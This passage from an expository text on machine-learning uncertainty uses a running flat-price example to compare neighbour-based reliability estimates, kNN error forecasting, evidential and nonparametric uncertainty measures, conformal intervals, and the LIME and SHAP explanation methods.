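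It is also safer to take residuals from validation data, which the model has not seen, than from training data, where they are typically too small. The chapter describes comparing training residuals, but the documentation for DALEX's *predict_diagnostics*, the function that draws the plots, refers to neighbours in the validation data.

The chapter's other tool is the local-stability plot. For each neighbour, it draws a curve of how the model's prediction would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed, and adds the neighbour's residual as a vertical bar. For our flat, each curve might show the predicted price of one neighbour as its area goes from 50 to 90 m². Curves that lie close together suggest that small differences between flats don't change the prediction much. Parallel curves suggest that the effect of area doesn't depend on the other features.

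For another *Titanic* passenger, Johnny D, the curves for age are far apart, which suggests an unstable prediction, but the residuals have mixed signs, so they don't indicate bias. Conversely, a model that predicted 300 for every flat would have perfectly stable curves but be badly biased for most of them, so the plot needs to show the residuals too.

### Two reliability estimates based on neighbours

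All of these methods look for bias in a group of cases. Bosnić and Kononenko, at the University of Ljubljana, asked the more practical question of whether they could use neighbours to identify in advance which individual predictions would have large errors. Their 2010 paper, *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, reports results for nine reliability estimates, two of which closely resemble quantities from the neighbour rule.

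The first is local cross-validation, which leaves out each of a case's nearest neighbours in turn, fits a model to the others, predicts the one left out, and averages the absolute errors. The result is very similar to the local residual in the numerator of residual conviction, except that each model is fitted only to the neighbourhood.

The second, called CNK, is the average outcome of the neighbours minus the prediction for the case. If a regression predicted 300 for our flat and its five nearest neighbours had sold for 340 on average, CNK would be +40, suggesting that the prediction is too low. The absolute version ignores the sign.

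CNK is not the same as the average signed residual. Writing f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction for neighbour i,

average of yᵢ − f(x) = average of [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)] + [average of f(xᵢ) − f(x)].

The first term on the right is the average residual. The second is the difference between the model's average prediction for the neighbours and its prediction for our flat. This difference may be entirely justified. If the neighbours are smaller flats that the model correctly prices at 270 on average, their average residual is zero but CNK is −30. We would then wrongly conclude from the −30 that the model overprices our flat.

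For a plain nearest-neighbour average, CNK is always zero if it uses the same neighbours as the prediction. The four flats that sold for 290, 320, 286 and 304 average 300, which is also the prediction, so the difference is zero whatever the flat later sells for. Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, therefore call CNK unsuitable for this kind of model. The average signed leave-one-out residual doesn't have this problem, because each neighbour's prediction comes from a slightly different set of flats.

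### How well the estimates predict errors

Bosnić and Kononenko tested the estimates on 28 datasets with eight types of model, 224 combinations in all. They left out each case in turn, computed the estimates and the prediction error, and counted a combination as a success if the two had a statistically significant positive correlation. They compared the signed version of CNK with the signed error and the other estimates below with the absolute error. These are the reported success rates for the types of model that suited each estimate best:

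| Estimate | Type of model | Share of datasets with success |
|---|---|---|
| CNK, signed | Regression trees | 86% |
| CNK, absolute | Linear regression, generalised additive models | 57% each |
| Local cross-validation | Support vector machines, random forests | 61% each |
| Local cross-validation | Locally weighted regression | 46% |

The 86% probably reflects a weakness of single regression trees. A tree gives the same prediction to every case in a large block, so the five nearest cases can often show where the block's average is wrong. More flexible models have less of this kind of error.

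The most successful single estimate combined the absolute CNK with the disagreement among 50 models trained on resampled data. It succeeded in 54% of the combinations. When Bosnić and Kononenko instead used part of the data to choose the best estimate for each dataset and model, the success rate was 73%, though they tested this on only 15 of the datasets.

The success rate varied widely between datasets. Across all estimates and models, it was 81% on a dataset about computer processors and 3% on one about fruit flies. Some of this variation comes from the criterion for success. A correlation has to exceed 0.44 to be significant with 20 cases, the size of the smallest dataset, but only about 0.11 with 294, the size of the largest. A fairly strong correlation in a small dataset may therefore count as a failure, while a weak one in a large dataset counts as a success.

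A reliability estimate's correlation with the prediction error can be statistically significant but very weak. When models predicted the time to recurrence for 1,035 breast cancer patients, only the combined estimate had a significant positive correlation with the error. That correlation was 0.071, which corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in errors. For local cross-validation it was 0.008. The documentation of Orange, a data analysis program, includes an example with similarly poor results for nearest-neighbour predictions on a prostate dataset, where the correlation is 0.07 for local cross-validation and 0.06 for the absolute CNK. The signed CNK reaches 0.23, presumably because the program uses different neighbours or weights for the prediction and for the estimate. Pevec's doctoral thesis on the reliability of individual predictions, *Ocenjevanje zanesljivosti posameznih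 napovedi pri nadzorovanem učenju*, concludes that for classification, estimates of this type are rarely useful on real data.

These tests measure whether an estimate predicts the size or direction of an error, not whether it identifies the cause. Local cross-validation could do well on a dataset where either noise or bias varies from place to place. Adding a signed estimate to the prediction is a more revealing test. This correction will improve new predictions if the neighbours' average residual is bias, but make them slightly worse if it is only noise. Kononenko and colleagues describe an application that used CNK to correct forecasts of a European country's electricity load. The corrected forecasts compared favourably with those corrected by a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating forecasts as new measurements arrive.

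### Adding up two estimates or using the neighbours directly

The Ljubljana researchers also compared two ways of building prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a new outcome with a given probability. One family of methods estimates model uncertainty and noise separately and adds the two variances. It trains many models on resampled data and uses the variance of their predictions as the model uncertainty, then trains another network on the residuals to estimate the noise.

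The other family uses similar cases directly. In one version, the average signed residual of the neighbours shifts the prediction, and the standard deviation of their residuals sets the width of the interval. This is the signed-residual method from the start of this section, except that it uses residuals from the training data and takes the nearest 5% of cases as neighbours.

The first approach estimates the two sources of error separately, but in the underpriced market it would probably get the split wrong. If all the resampled models predict about 300, their variance is close to zero. The noise network is then fitted to residuals of about 40, so the method would report a standard deviation of 40 for the noise and almost nothing for the model. Its 95% interval would run from about 221 to 379. The neighbour method would shift the prediction to 340 and give an interval from about 330 to 350.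 Both intervals contain the sale price of 340, so checking whether intervals contain the outcome would not reveal the mistake.

The results are consistent with this example, though they don't test it directly. On 36 real and artificial datasets, Kononenko and colleagues found that adding variances produced the widest intervals, some of which contained every test outcome. The neighbour methods mostly produced the narrowest intervals, but the very narrowest usually contained none of the outcomes. Quantile regression forests, which weight similar cases by how often decision trees group them together, came closest to the intended coverage. Pevec and Kononenko (2014) also found that one neighbour method outperformed all the others, and that the first family always gave valid intervals but took more computing time. Pevec's thesis combines the two families and reports more robust intervals. None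 of these methods guarantees its coverage as later conformal methods do.

### Residuals large enough to suggest a missing feature

A correct estimate of the noise doesn't show whether recording a new feature could reduce it. Hazard and colleagues propose using the Howso method's missing certainty ratio, a feature's average residual divided by its deviation, to decide where to look for missing features. An investigator would start with features that have both a high ratio and strong signs of a causal link to other features, record a candidate for the missing feature, and then recompute everything. In their example of the pond and the sluice gate, the river's ratio is high once its level is recorded, so the search moves upstream. They add that this search, like any causal claim, requires outside information and experiments.

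However, the ratio can be high even when no missing feature could explain the differences in price. Suppose that 1,000 flats have identical records and that their prices differ purely by luck, with a standard deviation of 25. The average absolute residual would be about 20. The deviation could be much smaller, because it comes from a search that includes the price itself and would therefore find flats that sold for almost the same amount. Model error also raises the ratio, because the numerator is an ordinary residual that includes any local bias. The ratio of about 13 for our flat database is therefore a reason to look for a missing feature, but only weak evidence that there is one.

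A more direct test is to record the candidate feature and estimate the noise again. Tong and colleagues did this with measurements from 112 lakes in the southern Blue Ridge Mountains. The estimated noise variance in acidity was 0.082 when they compared lakes with similar calcium levels and 0.088 when they compared lakes by location. It fell to 0.054 when they used both features, so about a third of what looked like noise among lakes with similar calcium levels was related to their location.

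## Estimating the two uncertainties before the outcome is known

A buyer deciding whether to rely on the estimate of 300 needs a warning before the flat sells. Residual conviction comes too late because it requires the sale price. But the neighbours have already sold, so the buyer can look at the model's errors on them, their sale prices, and how far they are from our flat.

### Forecasting the error from past errors

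The local residual is already a rough forecast of the error on our flat. Matabuena, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *kNN Algorithm for Conditional Mean and Variance Estimation with Automated Uncertainty Quantification*, use a similar average to estimate the noise variance. They split the data, predict the mean outcome from neighbours in one part, compute residuals on another part, and average the squares of the k nearest residuals:

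σ̂²(x) = (1/k) Σ [yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)]²,

where m̂ is the estimated mean. The result is 18 for the steady market and 1,612 for the erratic one, or standard deviations of about 4 and 40.

As the data grow, this estimate approaches the true noise variance, provided that m̂ approaches the true mean. A neighbour average does so under standard conditions, but a model with a local bias does not, which is why the estimate for the underpriced market is also 1,612. In that market, 40 is a good forecast of the size of the next error but a poor estimate of the noise.

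Wani, Beckers and colleagues (2017), in *Residual uncertainty estimation using instance-based learning with applications to hydrologic forecasting*, keep the signs of the errors and forecast their whole distribution. They wanted to put error margins around the river forecasts of an existing model. For each new forecast, their method works as follows:

1. Describe the situation by a few variables, such as the forecast water level and the latest observed error, and divide each by its standard deviation.
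2. Find the k past forecasts made in the most similar situations. Most of their tests use k = 99.
3. Sort the errors of those forecasts and read off percentiles. The 5th and 95th percentiles give a 90% interval for the new error.

In the underpriced market, all five past errors lie between +35 and +45. Even with such a small sample, adding these errors to the model's prediction of 300 would give an estimated sale price between 335 and 345.

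Wani and colleagues tested the method at three sites on the upper River Severn, for forecasts between 1 and 48 hours ahead. They first compared it with quantile regression, which fits a formula for each percentile of the error. The neighbour intervals contained more of the observed water levels in 67% of 60 comparisons and were narrower in 73%. UNEEC, a more elaborate method, groups past situations into overlapping clusters and trains a model to predict the percentiles. Compared with UNEEC's intervals, the neighbour intervals contained more of the observations in 60% of 30 comparisons but were narrower in only 36%.

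On the River Brue, the neighbour method's 90% intervals contained 84% of later flows and averaged 0.21 cubic metres per second in width. UNEEC's intervals contained 88% but were more than six times as wide. The latest observed errors seem to have been very informative there, and the neighbour search could use them directly.

In another test on the Brue, Wani and colleagues gave the model a constant bias by adding one unit to every forecast. The neighbours' errors also moved by about one unit, and the intervals remained almost as reliable as before. The method can therefore produce good intervals from a biased model. However, it does not separate the causes of the error, and Wani and colleagues describe methods of this type as lumping all sources into one "residual uncertainty".

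The method assumes that similar situations produce similar errors and that the past resembles the future. A new dam would violate the second assumption. The first holds less well for extreme events, because the search can only return past situations. The highest flow in the searchable record for the Brue was 15.4 cubic metres per second, but the test year reached 29.9, and the intervals for the highest flows were less reliable than the rest. *KNN vs. Bluecat*, a later comparison of a neighbour method with a statistical one, found that they performed equally well in two case studies, although the statistical method had firmer theoretical foundations.

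### How many past errors to average

Averaging past errors involves the same trade-off between noise and distance as averaging prices. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024) study this trade-off for predictions on a map in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*. They argue that any estimate of a model's average error at chosen places should, at a minimum, converge to the true value as observations fill the map more and more densely.

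They prove that several common estimates can fail to meet it:

- The average error over all held-out cases is the same wherever the prediction is made. It cannot be right for both an easy district and a hard one.
- The error on the single nearest case comes from closer and closer by as data accumulate, but it is still one noisy error.
- A rule that sets k from the number of cases alone, such as the square root of n, can also fail. If k stays below some limit, the noise never averages out. If k grows without limit, there is always some arrangement in which new cases arrive so slowly near the target that the k nearest still include too many distant ones.

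Their own method chooses k by looking at where the cases are. For a single flat, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is off by no more than

Lρₖ + Δ√(½ ln(2/δ)) / √k.

Here ρₖ is the distance to the k-th neighbour, L is a limit on how fast the average error can change with distance, and Δ is the largest possible error. The first term grows with k and the second shrinks, and the method sets k to the power of 2 that makes their sum smallest.

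Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, the average error changes by at most L = 1 per kilometre, and δ is 0.1. With 1,000 sales per square kilometre, the best choice is k = 64. Those sales lie within about 140 metres, and the bound is 0.14 + 0.15 ≈ 0.30. With 100 sales per square kilometre, the best choice is k = 16, within about 230 metres, and the bound is 0.53. A bound this loose gives little information about the actual error, but it is still useful for choosing k. In practice L is usually unknown, and Burt and colleagues set it to 1. Convergence still holds, but the chosen k depends on the units of distance.

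In one experiment, they trained a model on 40,000 sales of flats in England and Wales in 2023, all outside London, and estimated its error on 1,000 flats in London. The held-out data contained about 31,000 other sales outside London and 21,000 inside. The average error on all the held-out data badly underestimated the error in London, because the model did better elsewhere. Both neighbour estimates, with k = 1 and with the adaptive k, came reasonably close.

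The noise in single-neighbour estimates averages out over many target flats. It didn't average out when the target was wind speed at one Chicago airport, where only the adaptive method did well. For air temperature in five American cities, the overall average did slightly better than the adaptive method.

The proof assumes that errors are bounded, that the noise is independent, and that the average error changes smoothly from place to place. The rent-control law in the earlier example would violate the last assumption, because errors jump at the cut-off year. Burt and colleagues estimate the total error, which combines noise and model error.

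### Conflicting neighbours and distant neighbours

Conflicting outcomes among close neighbours suggest noise, while a lack of close neighbours suggests too little data. The earlier question of whether a flat will sell within a month ("quick") or not ("slow") illustrates how a method can measure both.

Evidential k-nearest neighbours, which Denœux introduced in 1995, treats each neighbour as a piece of evidence that weakens with distance. A neighbour at distance d gives its own outcome a mass (a share of belief) of

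αe^(−γd²),

and gives the rest to "either", which expresses ignorance. The constant α is usually 0.8, and γ sets how fast the evidence weakens. Dempster's rule then combines the neighbours. It multiplies their masses, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1.

Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning*, compute two quantities from the combined masses m:

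discord = −Σ m(A) log₂ BetP(A)

non-specificity = Σ m(A) log₂ |A|.

The sums are over the three sets A ("quick", "slow" and "either"), and |A| is the number of outcomes in A. BetP is the probability obtained by dividing the mass on "either" equally between the two outcomes. With two outcomes, non-specificity equals the mass on "either".

Suppose two neighbours are at distance zero, one quick and one slow. Each assigns 0.8 to its own outcome and 0.2 to "either". Multiplying these values gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for quick, 0.16 for slow, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "either", and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the contradiction. We discard the 0.64 and divide the others by 0.36, which gives 0.44 for quick, 0.44 for slow and 0.11 for "either". Quick and slow each have a probability of 0.5, whose base-2 logarithm is −1, so the discord is 0.89. The table also shows neighbours so distant that each assigns only 0.1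 to its own outcome.

| Two neighbours | Mass on quick | Mass on slow | Non-specificity | Discord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, conflicting | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Close, both quick | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Distant, conflicting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Distant, both quick | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

The method separates the cases well here, but it gives strange results with more neighbours. Suppose ten flats are at distance zero, and seven of them sold quickly. The discord is then only 0.02, even though the entropy of a 70% chance, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is 0.88 on the same scale. Dempster's rule treats the ten flats like ten witnesses to one fact, so a majority of seven to three is nearly conclusive. For the same reason, ten distant neighbours that agree reduce the non-specificity from 0.81 to 0.35, although none of them is any closer.

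Hoarau and colleagues used the two quantities for active learning, in which a program chooses which cases a person should label next. Using seven neighbours, they ran 100 trials on each of 15 datasets and compared their method with the common strategy of labelling the case with the least certain prediction. Averaged over the labelling process, their method was the most accurate on ten datasets and tied on another. Its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant on four of the ten. On a dataset of two dog breeds, it reached 99% of full accuracy with 82% fewer labels, while the common strategy did so with 62% fewer.

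The best results came from giving discord four times the weight of non-specificity. This makes sense because discord is high near the boundary between two classes, where extra labels help to locate the boundary. Discord also reflects noise, which extra labels cannot reduce. Non-specificity has a second cause too, which is uncertainty among the people who labelled nearby cases. Hoarau and colleagues therefore say that discord and non-specificity resemble data and model uncertainty but are not equivalent to them.

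### Estimating a probability and its likely error

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) introduces NUQ, a method that treats the neighbours as a sample. It uses the weighted share of quick sales among them, η̂, to estimate the true chance of a quick sale, η. Even someone who knew η would guess wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), which is the data uncertainty. Guessing from η̂ instead raises the chance of a mistake by at most 2|η̂ − η|.

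In large samples, η̂ − η is roughly normal with mean zero and variance

τ² = Cη(1 − η) / (N p(x)),

where N is the number of training cases, p(x) is their density around x, and C depends on how the weights fall off with distance. The average size of such a normal quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Putting estimates in place of the unknown values gives

data uncertainty = min(η̂, 1 − η̂)

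model uncertainty = 2√(2/π) τ̂.

The formulas simplify if all cases within a fixed radius count equally and the rest are ignored. The variance is then η̂(1 − η̂) divided by the number of cases within the radius. If seven of ten nearby flats sold quickly, the data uncertainty is 0.30 and the model uncertainty is 0.23. If 70 of 100 sold quickly, the data uncertainty is still 0.30 but the model uncertainty falls to 0.07. NUQ therefore handles an uneven split much better than evidential neighbours do.

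NUQ does worse when all the neighbours agree, because the estimated variance η̂(1 − η̂) is then zero and the formula gives a model uncertainty of zero, however distant the neighbours are. Evidential neighbours, by contrast, gave two distant quick sales a non-specificity of 0.81. A practical version of NUQ would need a minimum value for the estimated variance.

NUQ can search for neighbours in a trained neural network's representation, so the network needs no retraining. In a demonstration with two interlocking crescents of points, NUQ found the unreliable region between them from only 200 labelled points. DDU, another method for single networks, missed that region with 200 points but gave similar results with 2,000. Kotelevskii and colleagues also report strong performance on image and text classification. They allow for new cases with an unusual mix of features but assume that the chance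 of each outcome, given the features, has not changed.

### Choosing what to collect next

Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025) follow up the evidential method in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, where they use the two uncertainties to decide what information to collect. They accept a prediction if only one class is plausible for the new case. Otherwise, they compare the two uncertainties. If model uncertainty is at least as large as data uncertainty, they label more training cases. If it is smaller, they collect another type of information about the case itself.

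For our flat, this could mean finding more sales or sending someone to look at the view. The paper proves that an additional type of information cannot raise the data uncertainty on average, but may leave it unchanged. In an experiment with hospital records, the model identified none of the patients with *E. coli* infections from basic records such as age and blood pressure. Adding laboratory tests raised the share identified to 2%, and adding bacterial cultures raised it to 40%. For high blood fats, however, the basic records alone did best.

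The rule assumes that the two uncertainties are on comparable scales, which the authors call a reasonable default. They tried eight ways of estimating the uncertainties, including evidential neighbours, on three datasets. Ensembles of neural networks worked best overall, so neighbours are not necessarily the best basis for such a rule.

### Why dense data do not rule out model error

Suppose that 1,000 flats just like ours have sold, with a noise of 4 in their prices. Their average price would lie within about 0.25 of the true mean, and any measure of model uncertainty based on the density of the data would be close to zero. But a straight line fitted to prices across the whole city might be 40 too low for these flats.

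Density shows how accurately the neighbours' average can estimate the local mean. That is what we need to know if the prediction is that average, but other models' predictions can differ from it. Dense data don't prevent the straight line's error, but they make it easy to find, because someone can compare the prediction with the prices of close neighbours.

The choice of distance can also hide an error. If a network ignores the year of construction, its representation may give our flat many close neighbours with conflicting prices. Both NUQ and evidential neighbours would attribute the conflict to the data, although a network that used the year could resolve it.

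### Conformal prediction: an interval from past residuals

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval with guaranteed coverage, which is the share of new outcomes that fall inside it. The errors come from calibration cases, which the model was not trained on. Suppose the calibration cases for our model are the ten neighbours from the steady and erratic markets, with absolute residuals of

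2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 35, 38, 40, 42 and 45.

If our flat comes from the same mixture as these ten, its absolute residual is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, of being 45 or less. The interval is 300 ± 45, or 255 to 345. With a larger calibration set of n cases, a 90% interval uses the residual whose rank is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.

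The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, provided the cases are exchangeable, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. A general rise in prices after calibration would violate this condition.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all flats. In the steady market, an interval of ±45 is far too wide and contains nearly every price. In the erratic market, the chance that a new residual stays below the largest of the five earlier ones is only 5/6, or 83%. Hoarau and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that coverage is typically too low in difficult regions and too high in easy ones.

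A local version divides each residual by an estimate of how difficult the case is. Suppose that other sales give a typical error of 4 for the steady market and 40 for the erratic one. The scaled residuals then run from 0.5 to 1.5 in the steady market and from 0.875 to 1.125 in the erratic one. The largest is 1.5, so the half-width becomes 1.5 times the difficulty:

| Market | Global interval | Scaled interval |
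|---|---|---|
| Steady | 255 to 345 | 294 to 306 |
| Erratic | 255 to 345 | 240 to 360 |

The global interval contains the eventual price of 340 in both markets. The scaled interval contains it only in the erratic one.

If the difficulty estimate is the neighbours' mean absolute residual, the scaled residual is the reciprocal of residual conviction. For our flat, it is 1 in the erratic market and 10 in the steady one. Conformal prediction can therefore supply the cut-off that residual conviction lacks. Flagging scaled residuals above 1.5, or equivalently residual convictions below 0.67, would wrongly flag at most one ordinary flat in 11. This limit does not depend on errors following an exponential distribution.

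Because the calculation ignores the signs, the underpriced market would get the same interval as the erratic one.

Other methods also adapt the interval. Mondrian conformal prediction sorts the calibration cases into groups chosen in advance and builds a separate interval for each group. Conformalised quantile regression predicts an upper and a lower limit for each case, then adjusts both by a margin learned from the calibration cases. Both methods can produce wide intervals for some cases and narrow ones for others, but neither identifies the reason for the difference.

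### ConformaDecompose: how much of the width comes from unlike cases

*ConformaDecompose*, the method of Yapicioglu and colleagues, tries to explain the width of a single interval. It starts from the scaled version and follows these steps:

1. Estimate how unstable the prediction is. For a random forest, this is the standard deviation of the predictions of its trees. It stays fixed from here on.
2. Sort the calibration cases into K clusters, using their features, their predictions and the instability of those predictions.
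3. Compute the interval with all calibration cases at full weight.
4. Reduce the weight of the cluster least similar to the case in question to almost nothing, and recompute the interval. Keep the change if the interval does not get wider.
5. Repeat with the next least similar cluster until only the most similar one has full weight.

The total reduction in width, divided by the original width, is the reducible share.

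If we use unscaled residuals for simplicity and remove the five erratic sales from the ten calibration sales, the interval for a steady flat shrinks from ±45 to ±6. The reducible share is therefore 87%, even though the model and the noise haven't changed, because the original interval was wide from pooling different kinds of flats.

In the paper's main example, a random forest estimates the price of a seven-year-old used car listed at about $40,300. The calibration set contains about 73,000 other listings in four clusters. The interval's width falls from $4,855 to $4,545, so 6.4% of it is reducible. The biggest contribution comes from a cluster of cars that are almost 20 years old on average and cost about $8,000. Reducing that cluster's weight narrows the interval by $605.

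The other three clusters change the width by +$169, −$14 and +$141. All four changes add up to −$310, which matches the total reduction. That total includes the two increases, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that is supposed to reject any step that widens the interval. Keeping only the two reductions would have given a share of nearly 13%.

The reducible share for this car also depends heavily on the number of clusters:

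| Number of clusters | Reducible share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.4% |
| 6 | 23.2% |
| 8 | 18.8% |

Yapicioglu and colleagues interpret the peak at six as the level of detail that best fits the market. A single car is weak evidence for this, and choosing the number with the largest reduction also favours reductions that arise by chance.

They then tested the method on four benchmark datasets, with five clusters and a target coverage of 90%:

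| Dataset | Mean width before | Mean width after | Reduction | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 10.0 | 9.3 | 7% | 89% | 87% |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 5.6 | 4.9 | 13% | 89% | 87% |
| Aerofoil noise | 7.8 | 7.0 | 10% | 89% | 87% |
| Age of abalone | 6.7 | 5.7 | 15% | 91% | 85% |

I calculated the reductions from the widths. The paper gives reducible shares of only 0.1% to 1.0% for these datasets and doesn't explain the difference.

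The narrower intervals also miss more outcomes. If errors are normal, lowering the coverage from 91% to 85% narrows an interval by about 15%, which is the entire reduction on the abalone data. Lowering it from 89% to 87% narrows an interval by about 5%, which would account for most of the reduction on the power plant data and about half of it on the aerofoil data. On the Parkinson's data, ordinary scaled intervals were only 1.5 wide at 89% coverage, so localising the calibration was far less effective there than a good difficulty estimate.

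The paper also tests whether the reduction in width is larger where the model is less stable. The correlation between the absolute reduction and instability is between 0.46 and 0.99, but much of it is built in because the method multiplies every interval by the instability estimate. That multiplication cancels out of the reducible share, whose correlation with instability ranges from −0.60 to 0.90. For one model of the abalone data, the correlation changes from 0.63 with five clusters to −0.60 with eight.

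Yapicioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not estimate true data or model uncertainty and does not capture the effect of a wrong type of model. In the underpriced market, removing every dissimilar sale would still leave absolute residuals of 35 to 45. The unscaled interval would stay at 300 ± 45, and the method would treat the bias of 40 as part of the width it cannot reduce.

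## How LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction

Unlike the neighbour methods, LIME and SHAP use no recorded outcomes. They explain the prediction of 300 by measuring how the model's predictions change when some of the flat's features change.

Suppose the model uses only area and location. Its average prediction over all flats is 250. If we keep our flat's area and fill in the locations of other flats, the predictions average 290. If we keep its location and fill in other areas, they average 270. With our flat's own area and location, the model predicts 300.

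### LIME: fitting a simple model to altered copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It treats the model as a black box and works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by replacing some of its features at random. For a text, this means deleting words.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the predictions.
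3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with only a few features, to the weighted predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

More formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = e^(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here x is the original case, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which features the copy keeps. The bracket is the gap between the black-box model's prediction f(z) and the simple model's approximation of it. The weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and the kernel width σ sets how fast. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any g with more than K features, which limits an explanation to K features. They choose these features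 with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

For our flat, suppose the four combinations of kept and replaced features are equally common among the copies. Copies with nothing replaced have a weight of 1, those with one feature replaced ½, and those with both replaced ¼. The fit then gives area a coefficient of 33.3 and location 13.3. With the constant of 254.4, these add up to 301.1 instead of 300. The totals differ slightly because area alone adds 40 and location alone adds 20, but both together add only 50, which a linear model cannot reproduce.

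The copies that make up LIME's neighbourhood are artificial, so they have no sale prices, only the model's predictions. LIME can therefore show how the model behaves near our flat, but not whether it is right. In the underpriced market, where the model is about 40 too low for every flat like ours, LIME's simple model would reproduce the low predictions and the explanation would not reveal the bias.

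A person can spot a fault in a model if the explanation names a feature that shouldn't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of these were in the atheism group. Comparing errors on similar messages from the same collection would probably not have revealed this fault, because "Posting" predicts the group just as well there.

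### Kernel width, bins and random sampling

LIME's results depend on the kernel width. These are the coefficients for our flat with three different sets of weights:

| Weight, one feature replaced | Weight, both replaced | Area | Location | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 302.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 301.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 30.9 | 10.9 | 300.1 |

With other numbers, even the sign could change. If knowing the area raised the estimate by 40 on its own but lowered it by 20 once the location was known, equal weights would give area +10, while a very narrow kernel would give it almost −20. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) reports a sign change for a model trained on wine data.

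Very small widths cause a different problem: nearly all the copies have weights close to zero, so the small penalty that LIME's standard software places on large coefficients outweighs the copies and pushes every coefficient towards zero. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) got coefficients of zero for a wine classifier with a width of 0.1. With the default width, the explanation isn't very local. Under the formula Garreau and von Luxburg give for that width, a copy that differs from the original on every feature still has about half the weight of one that matches on all of them, though they consider the width satisfactory.

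The software also sorts each numeric feature into bins, four by default, and records only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that any two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Cases on either side of a boundary may get quite different ones. Suppose that floor areas range evenly from 20 to 120 m² and that a linear model adds 3.5 for each square metre. By their formula, the coefficient for area is 3.5 times the difference between the average area in the flat's own bin and the average across the other bins:

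| Flat's area | Four bins | Five bins |
|---|---|---|
| 69 m² | −58 | 0 |
| 71 m² | +58 | 0 |

The model's predictions for these two flats differ by only 7. With four bins, a boundary at 70 m² separates the flats and gives them opposite coefficients for area. With five bins, both flats are in the middle bin and area appears not to matter.

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, ran LIME ten times on one patient's record for each of six combinations of medical dataset and model. For each pair of explanations, they took all the features listed in either and calculated the share that appeared in only one. The average share ranged from 9% to 58% across the six combinations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, points out that someone who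 sees such changes cannot tell whether they come from LIME or from the model.

The simplest remedy is to use more copies. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of copies grows, although a narrow kernel may require far more copies. Zafar and Khan replace the random copies with real cases. Their variant, DLIME, groups the training cases into clusters, finds the cluster that contains the new case's nearest neighbour, and fits a linear model to that cluster. DLIME gave the same explanation in all ten runs.

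A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. Zafar and Khan divided each dataset into only two clusters, so the neighbourhoods were very broad, and their smallest dataset had 80 patients and 20 features. They acknowledge that a small dataset may make the explanations less accurate. DLIME uses real cases, but like LIME, it explains the model's predictions without checking them against outcomes.

Other variants stay closer to the original LIME. *MeLIME* (2020) describes K-LIME, which also divides the data into clusters but chooses the number of clusters that makes the linear models fit best. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes GLIME, which draws most of its copies from near the case so that it doesn't have to give distant ones tiny weights, and OptiLIME, which searches for the kernel width that best balances accuracy and stability.

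### SHAP: dividing the prediction among the features

SHAP replaces LIME's freely chosen weights with a rule from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players according to what each adds to groups of the others. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, two of the Ljubljana researchers, applied his method to predictions in 2010. The method became widely known after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP.

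The features are the players. Write v(S) for the average prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and M for the number of features. The share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j, including the empty set. The second bracket is the amount that learning feature j adds when we already know the features in S. The factor in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Each φⱼ is therefore the average change from learning feature j, over all orders of learning the features.

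Our flat has two features and so two orders:

| Order | Area adds | Location adds |
|---|---|---|
| Area first | 290 − 250 = 40 | 300 − 290 = 10 |
| Location first | 300 − 270 = 30 | 270 − 250 = 20 |
| Average | 35 | 15 |

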